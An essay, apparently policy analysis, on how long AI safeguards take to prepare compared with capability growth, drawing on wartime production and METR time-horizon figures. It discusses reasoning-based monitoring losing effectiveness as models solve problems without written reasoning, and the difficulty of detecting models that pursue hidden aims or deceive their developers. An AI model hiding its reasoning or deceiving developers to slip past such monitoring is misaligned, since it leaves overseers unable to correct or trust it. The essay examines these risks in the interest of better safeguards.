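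A government that starts from nothing needs longer. Britain announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, with £100 million in initial funding, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. According to government announcements at the time, the institute had just over 30 technical staff when it published its first test results in May 2024, 13 months after the taskforce was announced.

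New legal powers may take even longer to put in place. Amodei would like Congress to give the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence the power to decide when a pause in training is warranted. In 1940, Congress took three months to pass one tax law, even though France had already been defeated. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Amodei, also describes political institutions as very slow to act.

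Laws matter here because companies are reluctant to act alone. Anthropic's scaling policy now separates the steps the company plans to take regardless of its rivals from measures for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following unilaterally. American carmakers were similarly reluctant in 1941, and they converted to war production once the government had stopped car production across the industry.

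### Methods nobody has invented

Some safeguards depend on research that may not succeed. The clearest example is a reliable way to tell whether a model is pursuing aims it doesn't reveal.

Developers now watch for this partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This takes few resources, but it may be becoming less effective. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A safeguard can therefore go out of date while a company is still installing it, as aircraft models did before factories could deliver them.

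Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly on a full account of how neural networks operate. Over the past year it has turned to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams seem to want results sooner than a full account would arrive. The change also means that fewer people are working on the full account, which might have been the better safeguard if there had been time for it.

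Experts disagree about how long the missing methods will take to develop. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers, even with AI helping them, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align AI that is far more capable than people. Nobody has built such a system, so no track record can settle the question.

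### How far would AI get in the meantime?

METR measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. If that continues, the horizon after *T* months is today's multiplied by

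$$2^{T/3.6}$$

The table applies this to some of the lead times above and to the wartime averages for new aircraft plants. The last column uses METR's older estimate of a seven-month doubling time.

| Lead time | Doublings | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks, Anthropic's delay | 0.4 | 1.3-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 3 months, hiring auditors | 0.8 | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
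| 7½ months, automated attacks on filters | 2.1 | 4-fold | 2-fold |
| 14 months, broad security | 3.9 | 15-fold | 4-fold |
| 18 months, first aircraft from a new plant | 5.0 | 32-fold | 6-fold |
| 31 months, full operation of that plant | 8.6 | 390-fold | 22-fold |

A 32-fold rise would take the horizon from 27 hours to about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work. A 390-fold rise would take it to about five years of full-time work. If a safeguard took as long to prepare as wartime projects did, it would have to control models very different from the ones that prompted the warning.

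The long projections could easily be wrong. A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, and *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that this pace would slow in 2026 or 2027. It had not slowed by November, but 31 months is a long time for any trend to hold. A 32-fold longer horizon also doesn't mean 32 times the danger. METR's explanation, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, notes that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

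Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week pause on one model delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because the rest of the company's research continues. The pause still gives its security staff six extra weeks before that model exists. In the same modelling, a rule imposing a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every improved model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Those estimates are very uncertain, and they optimistically assume that the rule starts in January 2027.

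Anthropic has warned investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to the Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). Companies list even unlikely dangers when they warn investors, so the warning is weak evidence about how likely this is. But it is consistent with Anthropic's own dates for securing its model weights.

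### Could AI do the safety work itself?

The most hopeful possibility is that AI could shorten these lead times. Wartime factories had to train workers one by one, but a company with enough computing power can run thousands of copies of a model already able to do the job and set them to work on safety the day after a warning. As the models improve, the danger would grow, but they would also do the safety work faster.

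AI already does some of this work well. Anthropic runs automated attacks on its filters, and according to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), people using Claude have found more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. Maintainers then have to fix the flaws and users have to install the fixes, so part of the bottleneck moves to them.

AI also seems to be speeding up research inside the companies. METR had unusually close access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the difference. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed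 most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

This speed-up is in making AI more capable, and safety research might not benefit as much. A program can check whether a jailbreak works or a security flaw is real, but it is much harder to check whether a new test would reveal a dishonest model. METR recently asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is safety work, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes both tests.

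Suppose a safety project would take people 18 months, and that AI can do four-fifths of the work ten times as fast while the remaining fifth still needs human judgement. If the two parts must be done in sequence, the project takes about five months: 1.4 of AI work and 3.6 of human work. AI horizons would grow about 2.6-fold in that time, compared with 32-fold in 18 months. If AI can do only half of the work, the project takes about ten months and horizons grow nearly sevenfold. Even faster AI would save at most another 1.4 months in the first case and 0.9 months in the second, because the human work would still take as long.

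Computing power could become the next limit. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that achieving a twofold speed-up without running short of computing power for experiments rules out the strongest claims about such a bottleneck. He still thinks it plausible that one will appear later.

The results of AI labour may also be hard to trust. If the warning was that models deceive their developers, those models are a poor choice to design the test for deception. People could use older, weaker models that they understand better, or check the work by hand, but either would be slower. There is therefore a good case for using AI labour to repair software and attack filters, but a much weaker one for using it to decide whether a new model is safe.

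### What a company or government could prepare

Foreign orders in 1938–40 helped American aircraft production by paying for slow preparations before the United States needed the results. The equivalent for AI would be to start early on whatever takes longest.

Stronger security would require isolated networks and guarded buildings, which Anthropic has only begun to explore. A company can list the parts it would have to replace and order those that take longest to arrive now, even if it hopes never to cut itself off completely. Governments could prepare by keeping a reserve of trained evaluators with access agreements already signed. A full trial audit of an existing model would show companies and governments where records are missing, much as a trial order would have shown Ford how incomplete aircraft drawings could be.

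Legislators could also agree in advance who may stop a training run and on what evidence. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Laws drafted in advance may not fit the emergency that comes. The War Department prepared draft laws for a declaration of war, but the emergency came nineteen months before war was declared. A power that officials can use on several kinds of evidence would be safer than one that depends on a single expected event.

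Lifland sees Anthropic's 14-day wait as useful practice for a longer one. A company that has rehearsed a pause will know which jobs must continue and which staff can move to safety work. Safeguards that depend on how a particular model thinks are harder to prepare, because the next model may think differently. For those, it probably makes more sense to fund several lines of research at once, as the Manhattan Project did when its scientists could not tell which method would work.
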